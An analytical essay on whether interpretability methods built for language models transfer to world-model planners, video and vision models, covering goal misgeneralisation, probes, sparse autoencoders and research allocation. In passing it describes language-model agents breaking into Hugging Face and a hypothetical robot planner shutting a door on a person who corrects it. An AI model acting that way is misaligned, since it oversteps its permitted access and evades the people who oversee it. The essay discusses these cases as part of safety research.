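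Dreamer 4 keeps its predictions separate from its goals. Information about the task can reach the policy but not the part that predicts the game, so the task affects predictions only through the agent's actions. A researcher could therefore examine Dreamer 4's predictions without first working out its goals. A language model has no such division, since the same network produces both its predictions and its choices.

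Developers have good reasons to prefer a learned policy to a search. A policy produces actions quickly, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC's search takes 16 seconds per action. In the first Dreamer paper, *Dream to Control* (2019), the learned policy outperformed the alternatives, which included search, on 16 of 20 simulated control tasks and tied on the rest. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions to give its search a better starting point. Changes like this could gradually turn a planner whose goal is easy to replace into an agent whose goal is partly in its weights.

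### The coin at the end of the level

A learned policy can pursue the wrong goal even if its developers reward the right one. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In the standard example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to collect a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

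During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so collecting it and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

These agents learned in the game itself, without a world model, so the result applies to Dreamer only by analogy. A world model could make the problem worse if it learned from recordings in which the coin is always at the end. It might then predict only such levels, and an agent practising in them would never encounter a case where the two goals differ. A world model could also help if developers used it to generate more varied levels.

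*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve makes it less likely to learn the wrong goal, though it sometimes still does. The CoinRun agent had no overseer to evade, and its fault became obvious when someone moved the coin. The same fault would be much harder to find in an agent with thousands of possible tasks, because developers would have to guess which feature of the training data to change. For such an agent, it would be worth looking for the goal inside the policy.

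### What researchers have found inside video models

To find an unsafe plan inside a world model, researchers first have to know how it represents ordinary events. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of physics in V-JEPA 2's encoders and in another video model, VideoMAE-v2. They trained probes at every layer to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, the probes did little better than guessing until about a third of the way through the layers, where their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%.

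They also used simulated videos of a rolling ball to test which facts about motion the models represent. Probes could read the ball's speed from the early layers but its direction only from the same one-third point. To check that the models use this part of the network, the researchers suppressed some of its short-range processing. In one version of the test, accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78% to 52%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 34% to 30%.

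Joseph and colleagues found that the model scatters the ball's direction across many patterns of activations, whereas a physics program would store it as one or two numbers and reuse them. Probes could recover the direction from 40 to 50 separate patterns, which hardly overlapped with the patterns that distinguished impossible videos. The researchers conclude that this distributed representation is still enough to make physical predictions.

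This makes steering harder than it usually is in language models, where a single pattern can control behaviour as complex as refusing a request. When the researchers changed one pattern, the ball's apparent direction was more than 80° from the one they wanted. Changing all the patterns they had found at one layer reduced the error to less than half a degree. They measured the direction with a probe, so the test shows that they could control the probe's output, but not that they could control what the model predicts will happen next. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) builds on the same findings to intervene on VideoMAE's representations.

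The results are also weaker evidence about V-JEPA 2-AC than the shared name suggests. The planner encodes each video frame separately, and one frame can't show which way a ball is rolling, so its predictor has to infer motion from several frames. Joseph and colleagues studied only the encoder. Joseph works on Meta's JEPA team, so this is another case of a company examining its own models. Her earlier work includes two workshop papers on a Minecraft agent, so agents of this general kind haven't been entirely neglected.

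Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the predictors themselves in LeWorldModel, TD-MPC2 and an earlier version of Dreamer. They call a world model faithful if its representation keeps all the information about the state and its predictions match what really happens. To check the predictions, they compared the list of numbers the model predicts for the result of a series of actions with the list its encoder produces after those actions are actually taken. In a faithful model, the two lists would be the same.

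None of the three models was faithful, even on tasks as simple as balancing a pole on a moving cart. When the models learned from images, their predictions for the pole and cart drifted from reality within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Yet Dreamer and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these agents learned shortcuts for the task, or that the policy makes up for errors in the predictor. The test episodes used random actions, which may have made the predictions look worse by producing situations that were rare in training.

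If a Dreamer agent's policy doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, its forecasts may reveal little about what it will do. Probes would not necessarily reveal the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately added errors to a model's predictions but left its representation of the present intact. A probe still read the current state perfectly while the agent's performance fell.

One remedy is to build models that are easier to study. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that stays accurate over long forecasts with less than a tenth as many weights as the three systems. If researchers can make such models work outside simple environments, they could examine predictions that closely follow the real system.

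### If language models are not the route to human-level AI

Yann LeCun, a co-author of V-JEPA 2 and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching the world, and that intelligent machines will need to plan with a world model. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also doubts that language models are the right approach, because he thinks intelligence depends on learning from the consequences of one's own actions.

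If they are right, the most capable future planners could be systems that interpretability researchers have barely examined. The premise about frontier systems would then be false, and researchers would have many tools for reading concepts that a model can put into words but little experience with planners that don't use words.

LeCun argues that a system with explicit objectives would be easier to control than a language model, because developers could add safety limits to the score that its planner optimises. V-JEPA 2-AC gives this some support, since developers can inspect its goal and search. But a safety limit works only if the predictor correctly forecasts the harm. The kettle robot's plan would have met such a limit because its predictor missed the harm.

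The agents that broke into Hugging Face succeeded even though some of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which undercuts one of LeCun's arguments against language models. He argues that if each token has an independent chance *e* of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that *n* tokens stay on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at one in 10,000, a run of a million tokens would almost never succeed. The agents' errors were evidently not all irrecoverable, since a model can notice a failed command and try another. Assran and colleagues also report compounding error as one of the main limits of V-JEPA 2-AC.

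The same incident shows how much the two kinds of system differed in 2026. The language-model agents chose their own intermediate goals, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for moving a cup. This doesn't refute LeCun, because his claim is about human-level intelligence, and breaking into a computer system isn't evidence of understanding the physical world. But a system can become dangerous well before it matches humans at everything, so language models could be the greater danger for years even if he is right.

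Language models and world models may also be combined, rather than one replacing the other. Assran and colleagues want to let people state goals in language, which could lead to systems where a language model chooses the goals and a world model plans how to reach them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a way to recover a predictive model from a trained agent that was never given one, and finds that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent learns to handle longer goals. A capable language-model agent may therefore already contain a world model of some kind.

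Several results would suggest that agents built on world models were catching up:

- They would complete long tasks without people supplying the intermediate goals. V-JEPA 2-AC could start by picking up and placing a cup with only the final picture.
- They would succeed at goals unlike those in their training data. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that this remains difficult for a range of world models even when a new goal only recombines familiar situations and actions.
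- Their plans would get better with more searching, whereas in the two-room task more searching made them worse.
- One system would work across many kinds of task, including tasks on a computer, and match language-model agents given the same time and computing power.

For safety, the most important sign would be that the system accurately predicts how people respond to its actions. Researchers could test for this by adding a person who sometimes stops the robot, then checking whether the planner selects different actions when that person can intervene. A planner that started closing the kitchen door to keep the person out would need attention even if it still dropped the cup one time in five.

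## Whether methods developed on language models work on other networks

To find out why a planner had closed the kitchen door, someone would have to examine a predictor that has never processed a word. Most researchers would start with methods developed on language models. The safety case can justify neglecting networks like this predictor only if those methods work on them.

Three things could carry over from the study of language models:

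- tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders, which take in lists of numbers from any network
- findings about how networks represent things, for example that a single pattern of activations can control whether a model refuses a request
- habits of inquiry, such as changing activations to check whether a network uses the information a probe has read.

A method developed on language models can work on another network even when a finding from language models doesn't hold there. For example, probes could decode a rolling ball's direction from a video model, but no single pattern in the model controlled that direction.

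### Why transfer is plausible

Many other networks are similar in design to language models. For example, a vision transformer passes patches of an image through the same kinds of layers that a language model uses for tokens. Lin and colleagues concluded that methods for language models extend to multimodal models "with moderate adjustments", particularly when researchers can treat images and text alike.

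Separately trained networks also learn some of the same features. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues described "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same concepts in vision models with different designs, tasks and training data.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends this idea to different kinds of data. Pictures and text describe the same world, so networks that learn from either should represent that world more similarly as they grow. If so, findings about language models should often hold for vision models, and researchers could label a vision model's activations by matching them to a language model's.

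### Whether vision and language models converge

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then measured how far the two lists overlapped:

score = |*N*(picture) ∩ *N*(caption)| / *k*

where each *N* is a set of *k* nearest neighbours, here ten. For DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta that learned without captions or labels, and a language model with 3 billion weights, the score is 0.135. The models therefore share between one and two neighbours out of ten, while chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

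Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. In a small collection, both models may match a sports car with the same van because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test can't explain the whole drop.

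The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a length of 100 to 250 words. Agreement also levelled off among recent language models, even as they improved on reasoning tests.

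*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between networks came from how it was measured. Measures that compare whole representations give wide networks high similarity scores even when the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deep networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items were matched between networks and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence on whole-representation measures disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

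Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, partly defend the hypothesis. They compared 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test with the models' agreement with a vision model. The correlation was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, and it was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Clean captions therefore seem to matter more than long ones. But agreement between vision and language models was only just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data.

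Researchers disagree about whether larger models will close this gap. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) offers a proof that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, provided that their data show the same world and their training pairs up views of the same states. Balestriero and LeCun consider next-token prediction an inefficient way to learn this shared representation, and report that their encoder with 109 million weights aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. LeCun has long promoted the training method they recommend, but if they are right, ordinary language models are a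 poor choice for studying how vision models represent the world.

Coarse agreement may be enough to find the concept "person" in an unfamiliar network, but a monitor that must distinguish someone reaching for a robot's off switch from someone reaching past it needs the finer detail that the models differ on. These tests compare pictures with descriptions of their contents, so they also provide no evidence about how networks represent plans or overseers.

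### Technical obstacles

The Jacobian lens labels activations with words that a language model is ready to output. The vision model DINOv2 outputs only lists of numbers, so the lens has no words to use. An image classifier has names for its classes, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) found that these names can be enough for the lens to work.

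Researchers built lenses for 23 language models and for 19 vision transformers trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. For each of the 437 pairs of a language model and a vision transformer, they used almost 600 class names to find a rotation that lined up the two models' patterns. They then rotated the language model's pattern for a class they had not used to find the rotation, and added it to every patch of a picture.

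This steered the classifier towards the intended class in every pair and, on average, multiplied the odds of that class relative to the others by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, that was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own pattern. Steering language models with patterns from classifiers achieved 20%. About two thirds of the effect also reached closely related classes, which fits the evidence that vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories.

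The lens failed on DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Murphy and Brostow attached a simple classifier to each model, but the models' patterns matched those of language models less closely than patterns from networks with randomised layers did. The lens therefore works beyond language models, but it seems to need a network that has learned to produce named outputs. The predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC has no such outputs.

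Activation patching is easier to interpret in language models than in vision transformers because a token in a language model can draw only on earlier tokens. If a researcher replaces the activations at the token "Dallas", the activations at earlier tokens can't change. In a vision transformer, every image patch can draw on every other, so replacing the activations at one patch can change activations across the whole image.

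The activations at one image patch may also carry information about something elsewhere in the picture. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports features in DINOv2 that, when a picture contains a rabbit, are active everywhere except on the rabbit. A researcher who patched the background's activations could wrongly conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them. Patching can still be useful in such networks, as it was on Leela's chess network, where information also moves between squares in every direction.

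A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't name them. To interpret a language model's feature, researchers can read the passages that activate it. For a vision model, they have a set of image patches, and a feature that activates on brown, furry patches of a rabbit could represent "rabbit", "brown" or "fur". Some of DINOv2's features are active only at extra positions that don't correspond to any part of the image. Fel and colleagues linked these features to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting and motion blur. Probes avoid the naming problem because the researcher supplies the labels.

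A diffusion model runs the same network at every step of removing noise, so researchers who use causal tracing have to choose a step as well as a layer, and a change that matters early might do little later. Causal tracing located the recall of facts in the middle layers of language models, but Lin and colleagues report that concepts such as artistic style were spread across the layers of the denoising network in diffusion models. Researchers could still locate these concepts in the text encoder that processes the prompt. Sparse autoencoders have had some success despite the difference in design. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports using their features to steer a diffusion model's images.

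Activation patching needs a measure of how much the output changed. In the Dallas example, researchers can compare the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento". Continuous outputs, such as pictures or arm movements, have no such pair of answers, so researchers have to choose another measure. A poor choice can count a correct response as an error, as happened with reversed instructions in one robot study.

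Murphy and Brostow used patterns from language models to steer the text input of SDXL, an image generator. They used DINOv2 to identify which of 40 objects each picture showed. By that measure, SDXL drew the new object in 55% of pictures, compared with 89% when they used SDXL's own patterns. Errors by DINOv2 would affect both figures.

### Removing written words from CLIP's view

The clearest success for sparse autoencoders on a vision model involves a known weakness in CLIP. If somebody writes "tiger" across a picture of something else, CLIP may classify the picture as a tiger. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for the features that cause this error.

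The team trained autoencoders on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each autoencoder represented the 768 numbers that describe an image patch using 49,152 features. To find which features could control CLIP's output, the team set one feature at a time to a high value and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. They scored each feature by summing the squared changes, so a feature that moved all the probability to one word would score about 1, and one that spread it evenly over ten words would score about 0.1.

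In a late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested scored above 0.1. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". A quarter of the features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of CLIP's own neurons gave access to about 50. Much of this advantage comes from the autoencoder having 64 features for every neuron, since similar proportions of features and neurons could steer the output.

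To protect CLIP against written words, Joseph and colleagues added words to pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and found the features that became more active. They switched off 495 features and tested CLIP on three collections of pictures with misleading text. For comparison, they also tested Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name. The table shows how often CLIP classified the pictures correctly:

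| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Switching off the features lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.7 percentage points. The team claims state-of-the-art performance, but on its own the autoencoder beat the earlier method in only one collection, by one point. Switching off features also did little to correct some other faults. CLIP often confuses water birds and land birds because of the background, and removing background features raised accuracy on the worst-affected group only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

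The writing test favoured the autoencoder because the researchers knew which fault they were looking for and could produce as many examples as they needed. CLIP had also learned from captions, so its text encoder could supply words to describe its features.

The autoencoders used 300 to 700 features per image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in autoencoders for GPT-2. Joseph and colleagues suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways. But the number of active features also depends on how strongly training penalizes feature activation, and the GPT-2 autoencoders came from another project.

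### DINOv2 and the assumption of separate directions

According to the theory behind sparse autoencoders, most features point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they interfere little with one another. Fel and colleagues tested how well this theory describes DINOv2.

They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures and allowed it only eight active features per position. It still captured more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. By the usual measure, the tool had transferred successfully, but the features didn't fit the theory in several respects:

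- Three features were active across the whole dataset, though the theory expects features to be active only occasionally. They indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture.
- Many features pointed in similar directions. During training they moved further from the ideal of perpendicular directions than the random ones they had started from.
- Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The autoencoder had counted the two ends of a single scale as separate features.

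Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 instead places each patch among a few typical examples, or archetypes. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its activations would be the sum of the three positions. Attention could produce this arrangement. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of lists of numbers *v*, and the layer adds the results from all its heads:

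*y* = Σₕ Σᵢ *α*ₕᵢ *v*ₕᵢ, where the weights *α*ₕᵢ in each head are positive and add up to 1

An average always lies within the region between the points that went into it. If concepts are places in such a region, steering should move activations towards one of those places (an archetype) and stop there. Ordinary steering keeps adding a pattern, which could push the activations past the archetype to values the network never normally produces.

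About ten archetypes per image were enough to rebuild the activations more accurately than the autoencoder did. However, the archetypes can be different for every image, while the autoencoder's 32,000 features are fixed. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that other arrangements could produce similar results.

If they are right, the problem may extend beyond vision. Language models use the same kind of attention, so the argument from averages applies to them too. The apparent failure to transfer could be a flaw in the tool that researchers noticed only when they tried it on a different network.

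Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features that matter for a task. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the features most useful for reconstructing activations were not always the most useful for classifying pictures. Amplifying whichever features were active in a picture improved CLIP's accuracy by up to 4.12%. Amplifying only selected features improved it by up to 21.44%, in an experiment meant to find the upper limit.

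### Tools by kind of model

Tools have transferred to other networks better than findings have. Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders have all produced results outside language models, but researchers had to work out again where each network stores information and in what form. Research habits transfer most easily, because a random or shuffled control is as useful for a vision model as for a language model. Some habits can mislead, though, such as assuming that activations at a position describe the input at that position.

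This evidence only partly supports the premise about other models. Researchers who turned to a neglected kind of network would have plenty of tools to try, but they would have to test each one on that network before trusting it. The results so far mostly concern objects, movements and game moves, so even a tool that works may not detect a plan to circumvent a person.

| Kind of model | Works with little change | Works after adaptation | Untested or failing |
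|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that take images | Probes; causal tracing | Jacobian lens, extended into the image encoder; autoencoders trained on text, in later layers | Extracting whole circuits, still an open problem in 2025 |
| Image models trained with captions or class names | Probes | Sparse autoencoders, with names from pictures or a text encoder; Jacobian lens on classifiers, with class names as its vocabulary | Naming features that match no word on the researchers' list |
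| DINOv2 | Probes | Sparse autoencoders, though their assumptions fit poorly | Matching Jacobian-lens patterns with a language model's |
| Diffusion models | Steering through the text encoder | Causal tracing; steering with sparse autoencoders | Extracting whole circuits, still an open problem in 2025 |
| Robot controllers | Probes; steering in the language-trained part | Sparse autoencoders, often with separate positions; activation patching, with a measure of movement | Attribution patching in π0.5 |
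| World models and video encoders | Probes | Steering, by changing many patterns together | Reading a chain of thought, since there is none; finding plans that involve people |
| Game-playing networks | Probes; activation patching | Editing plans stored on a grid | Reading a chain of thought, since there is none; finding plans that involve an overseer |

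## How much effort should go to other models

Researchers can start on an unfamiliar network with probes, patching and sparse autoencoders, but they still have to find out what the network represents and where. Part of the safety case is that researchers are too scarce to spare for this work. But even if most of the danger lies in language models, the next researcher shouldn't necessarily study one.

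### Scarcity and two kinds of neglect

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by 2025. In a field of 300, moving 15 people away from language models would redirect only a twentieth of the researchers. Those 15 might be the first sizeable group to study planners built on world models.

The trade-off is often less direct, because people and money don't move freely between projects. Sonia Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024) introduced the Prisma toolkit for vision models. Her university laboratory supported the work with grants from Canadian research bodies and a bank, and that money might never have gone to research on Claude or Gemini. But the project also drew on people from the safety field. It developed partly within MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers,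 and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind collaborated on the post, using time he could have spent on language models.

The five premises, if true, support centering the field on language models, which means giving them most of the effort. Excluding other models entirely requires a further claim, that the first researchers to look inside a neglected kind of network would learn nothing useful that they couldn't have learned from a language model.

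A gap in the research can also be either deliberate or an accidental blind spot. Suppose a company decides not to study video planners this year because current ones need people to supply their intermediate goals. It records this reason and has an employee check each new release. A rival has never thought about such planners, and none of its staff could load one and record its activations. Both companies publish the same papers on language models, but the rival would probably not notice if a planner learned to shut the kitchen door on a cook who kept correcting it.

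### Whether work on other modalities is crucial

Joseph called building up research on other modalities (types of data, such as images or sound) "crucial for safety and alignment" because advanced AI systems will handle more than text. Her examples were Gemini, Claude 3 and the video generator Sora. Gemini and Claude 3 are language models that also take images, so they are a stronger reason to study how language models take in images than to study networks without a language model.

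One commenter on the post objected to the word "crucial". Researchers had not yet done anything useful with mechanistic interpretability in any domain, so the commenter found it odd to insist that they branch out. The commenter compared this to arguing that fusion researchers can't only study building power stations in the United States because many countries will eventually need them, when the main obstacle is getting fusion to work at all. The commenter still considered studying a variety of models a reasonable hedge, and thought researchers should check that other modalities don't pose extra obstacles.

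Results since 2024 weaken the claim that nobody had done anything useful, but they don't refute it. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, it learned something about the model that the transcripts alone couldn't have shown. Internal evidence also led Anthropic to the faulty training data that made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian. But the commenter's standard was that a useful method should do some specific thing better than existing methods, at least on a test problem, and neither case included such a comparison. *AuditBench* did, and its best tool worked without the model's internals.

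If the methods do now work on language models, the fusion comparison starts to support Joseph's position, because once one power station runs, engineers have good reason to ask whether its design would work elsewhere. The comparison also assumes that the problem is the same everywhere, as the physics of fusion is. The commenter asked why a method would solve the problem for language but not for vision. The Jacobian lens is a small example, since it works on language models but not on the vision model DINOv2. The first success also need not come from a language model. The most complete account so far of a learned planning algorithm comes from a Sokoban agent.

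Another commenter wanted more research on image models because it might help people understand language models. An image generator is far smaller than a language model that does comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain. Researchers also know more often what the ideal output is. For example, an image autoencoder compresses a picture and rebuilds it, so its ideal output is the original picture. Nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should assign to each possible next word.

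This commenter also suspected that language seems easier to understand than it is. Researchers typically pick a concept that already has a name and look for the part of the model that handles it. But a model may rely on something that helps it predict text and that people have never named, which the commenter called a "frobnoloid". Researchers who found one might dismiss it as uninterpretable. Images come with fewer ready-made concepts, so researchers who study them have to learn to deal with unnamed ones.

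In her reply, Joseph also suggested that other modalities could be the general case and language a special case. People have already divided the world into convenient pieces by naming them, and a model trained on text inherits those pieces. In her demonstration, an image classifier with only 1,000 class names to choose from labelled some children "abaya", a type of robe. Someone who reads a language model through its vocabulary may likewise get the nearest available word for a concept that has no word. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions she had yet to formalise.

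Later work gives some support to studying image models. Fel and colleagues' work on DINOv2 pointed to a flaw in sparse autoencoders that could also affect research on language models. *Prisma* reports that replacing a vision model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction sometimes improved the model's performance, which is surprising because a reconstruction normally loses information. However, no discovery in an image model has yet clearly helped someone catch a language model misbehaving.

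### Wentworth's case for image models

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim than Joseph. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* he writes that interpretability research should mostly focus on image networks and that "the field's current focus on LLMs is a mistake". He cares less about the internals of networks than about the patterns in the world that networks learn to represent. He thinks researchers can't say much about a representation until they understand the kind of thing it represents.

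Suppose a researcher finds a statistical link inside a language model between the words "human" and "dog". Wentworth thinks it is complicated to work out what this reveals about physical people and dogs. In an image generator trained on photographs, a link between the human and dog parts of a picture reflects something more direct, such as where dogs tend to be in relation to people. But the researcher must also work out how the network builds a person or a dog from simpler visual patterns, whereas in text the writer has already turned those patterns into words.

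Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that an image is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, whereas text is cleaner and closer to the concepts people think in. Wentworth replied that the step from raw data to concepts is one of the main things researchers need to understand.

Another commenter argued that interpretability is far from being able to tell whether an AI will kill people. Researchers are still asking basic questions, the commenter said, such as when networks learn separate modules and how they correct errors in their own activations, and the laws that answer these questions should be much the same whether a network learns from photographs or from web pages. Wentworth replied that the gap between the questions researchers ask now and the ones they need to ask is the problem, and that it seems so large largely because of the focus on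 language models.

Appealing to general laws answers Wentworth's charge that language models are the wrong thing to study, but it doesn't support concentrating on them. If the same laws hold in every network, researchers can study whichever is most convenient, and a Sokoban agent may be more convenient than Claude. If the laws differ, researchers need to study several kinds of network. The evidence so far is mixed, since tools transfer between kinds of network better than findings do.

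Wentworth's argument applies better to robots than to agents that work on computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted on files, servers and a scoring program, and a command to delete a folder is connected fairly directly to the folder. But the gap he describes also appears in research on deception. Activations that represent concealment could refer to a real reviewer or to a character in a story, and current detectors can confuse the two. Image models don't obviously solve this, because an image generator has no reviewer to deceive and can draw imaginary things as well as real ones.

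His experience also suggests that image models are not an easy way across the gap. He and a colleague spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would change meaningful variables inside an image generator, such as the position of one person's head. It didn't work very well, and he called the project "a pretty major mistake" because they learned so little from it. They had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest approach at every step, so a more careful attempt might still work.

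### Google DeepMind's criteria

One commenter compared interpretability methods to climbing equipment. If the equipment is meant for large cliffs, its makers should test it on large cliffs, even if the testers never reach the top. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing problems by three criteria:

- The work should address a problem on the critical path, meaning one that people need to solve for advanced AI to turn out well.
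- It should have a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real problem that tells researchers whether they are making progress. Finding a goal that someone has hidden in a test model is an example.
- Exploratory work should take place in a realistic setting, one that resembles important features of future systems, and should have a time limit.

None of these criteria requires a language model. The critical path favours language models on merit as long as the most capable systems are built around them. It could also include some work on robots, since Google DeepMind builds robot controllers and would need to know whether a planner's refusal stops the arm.

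Realism is also a good reason to study language models rather than a box-pushing game, which has no reviewer to deceive. But robot arms working near people and driving systems are realistic too. Realism therefore supports choosing frontier systems over toy ones, but not language models over systems that control movement.

Proxy tasks favour language models largely for convenience. *AuditBench* is a ready-made set of language models with known answers, and no comparable collection of world-model planners with hidden goals seems to exist. Researchers who insist on a ready-made task will therefore keep choosing the models that earlier researchers chose. They could instead build a task by training some planners to avoid a person who interrupts them and others to ignore that person, then checking whether an auditor could tell the planners apart. Needing known answers can even be a reason not to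 use language models, since researchers can check a Sokoban agent's plan but not a frontier model's intentions.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows how the best split of researchers depends on risk and transfer. Let *w* be the share of the risk that lies outside language models, counting only risk that interpretability could reduce. Let *x* be the share of researchers who study other models. The transfer rate *t* measures how much a language-model researcher's work helps with other models, so at *t* = 0.1, ten such researchers contribute as much to work on other models as one specialist.

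The effective effort on other models is then *x* + *t*(1 − *x*). Suppose that value is logarithmic in effective effort, which means that every doubling of effort is worth the same. The first few researchers then matter a great deal, and the three-hundredth matters little. The total value is

*V* = (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*) + *w* ln(*x* + *t*(1 − *x*))

At the best split, moving a little more effort to other models would gain exactly as much as it lost:

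(1 − *w*)/(1 − *x*) = *w*(1 − *t*)/(*x* + *t*(1 − *x*))

Solving this for *x* gives

*x* = *w* − (1 − *w*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

as long as *t* is smaller than *w*. Otherwise the best share is zero.

| Share of risk outside language models (*w*) | Transfer rate (*t*) | Best share of researchers for other models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.05 | about 5% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 30% | 0 | 30% |
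| 30% | 0.1 | about 22% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0% |

When *t* is smaller than *w*, the best split gives other models an effective effort equal to *w*, their share of the risk. Transfer from language models provides part of that effort, and specialists provide the rest. With *w* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.05, each provides about half. At *t* = 0.1, transfer provides all of it, so the best split includes no specialists.

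The result depends heavily on diminishing returns. If each additional researcher contributed as much as the first, the best share of effort for other models would be zero whenever they posed less than half the risk. Anyone who concludes that everyone should work on language models because most of the danger is there is assuming roughly constant returns. In interpretability research, returns seem likely to diminish, because the first people to study a network can try every existing tool on it.

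### What the calculation leaves out

The formula's most important omission is uncertainty about the transfer rate, *t*. Suppose that *w* is 0.3 and that researchers consider transfer rates of 0.05 and 0.55 equally likely. Using the average, 0.3, in the formula suggests that no work should go to other models. But if the true rate is 0.05, the best share for those models is about 26%, and the field would be badly neglecting them.

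Even a field that could never find out which rate was right should give other models about 16% of its effort, rather than use the average. That share has the highest expected value given both possibilities, because too little effort on other models loses much more when transfer is poor than it saves when transfer is good.

The field can still learn the actual rate, but only by working on other models. Research on Claude could not have shown that attribution patching is accurate in one robot controller and almost useless in another. This is a reason to do some exploratory work on other models even when the formula allots them no effort, because a small test could show that the assumed rate was far too high. The test is worth running if the result might change how the field divides its effort.

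Several other simplifications also affect the answer:

- Findings can transfer back to language models, as the commenter who favoured image models hoped. If they did so at the same rate, the best share with *w* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.1 would rise from about 22% to 26%.
- Transfer isn't a single number, because some tools carry over much better than others. A high average could hide a very low rate for the method that matters most.
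- The logarithm treats zero effective effort as infinitely bad, so at *t* = 0 it always recommends some work on other models, however small their share of the risk. That is too strong for a network that can only sort photographs.
- Expertise takes time to build. A field that waits until other models become dangerous may not have anyone ready to study them.

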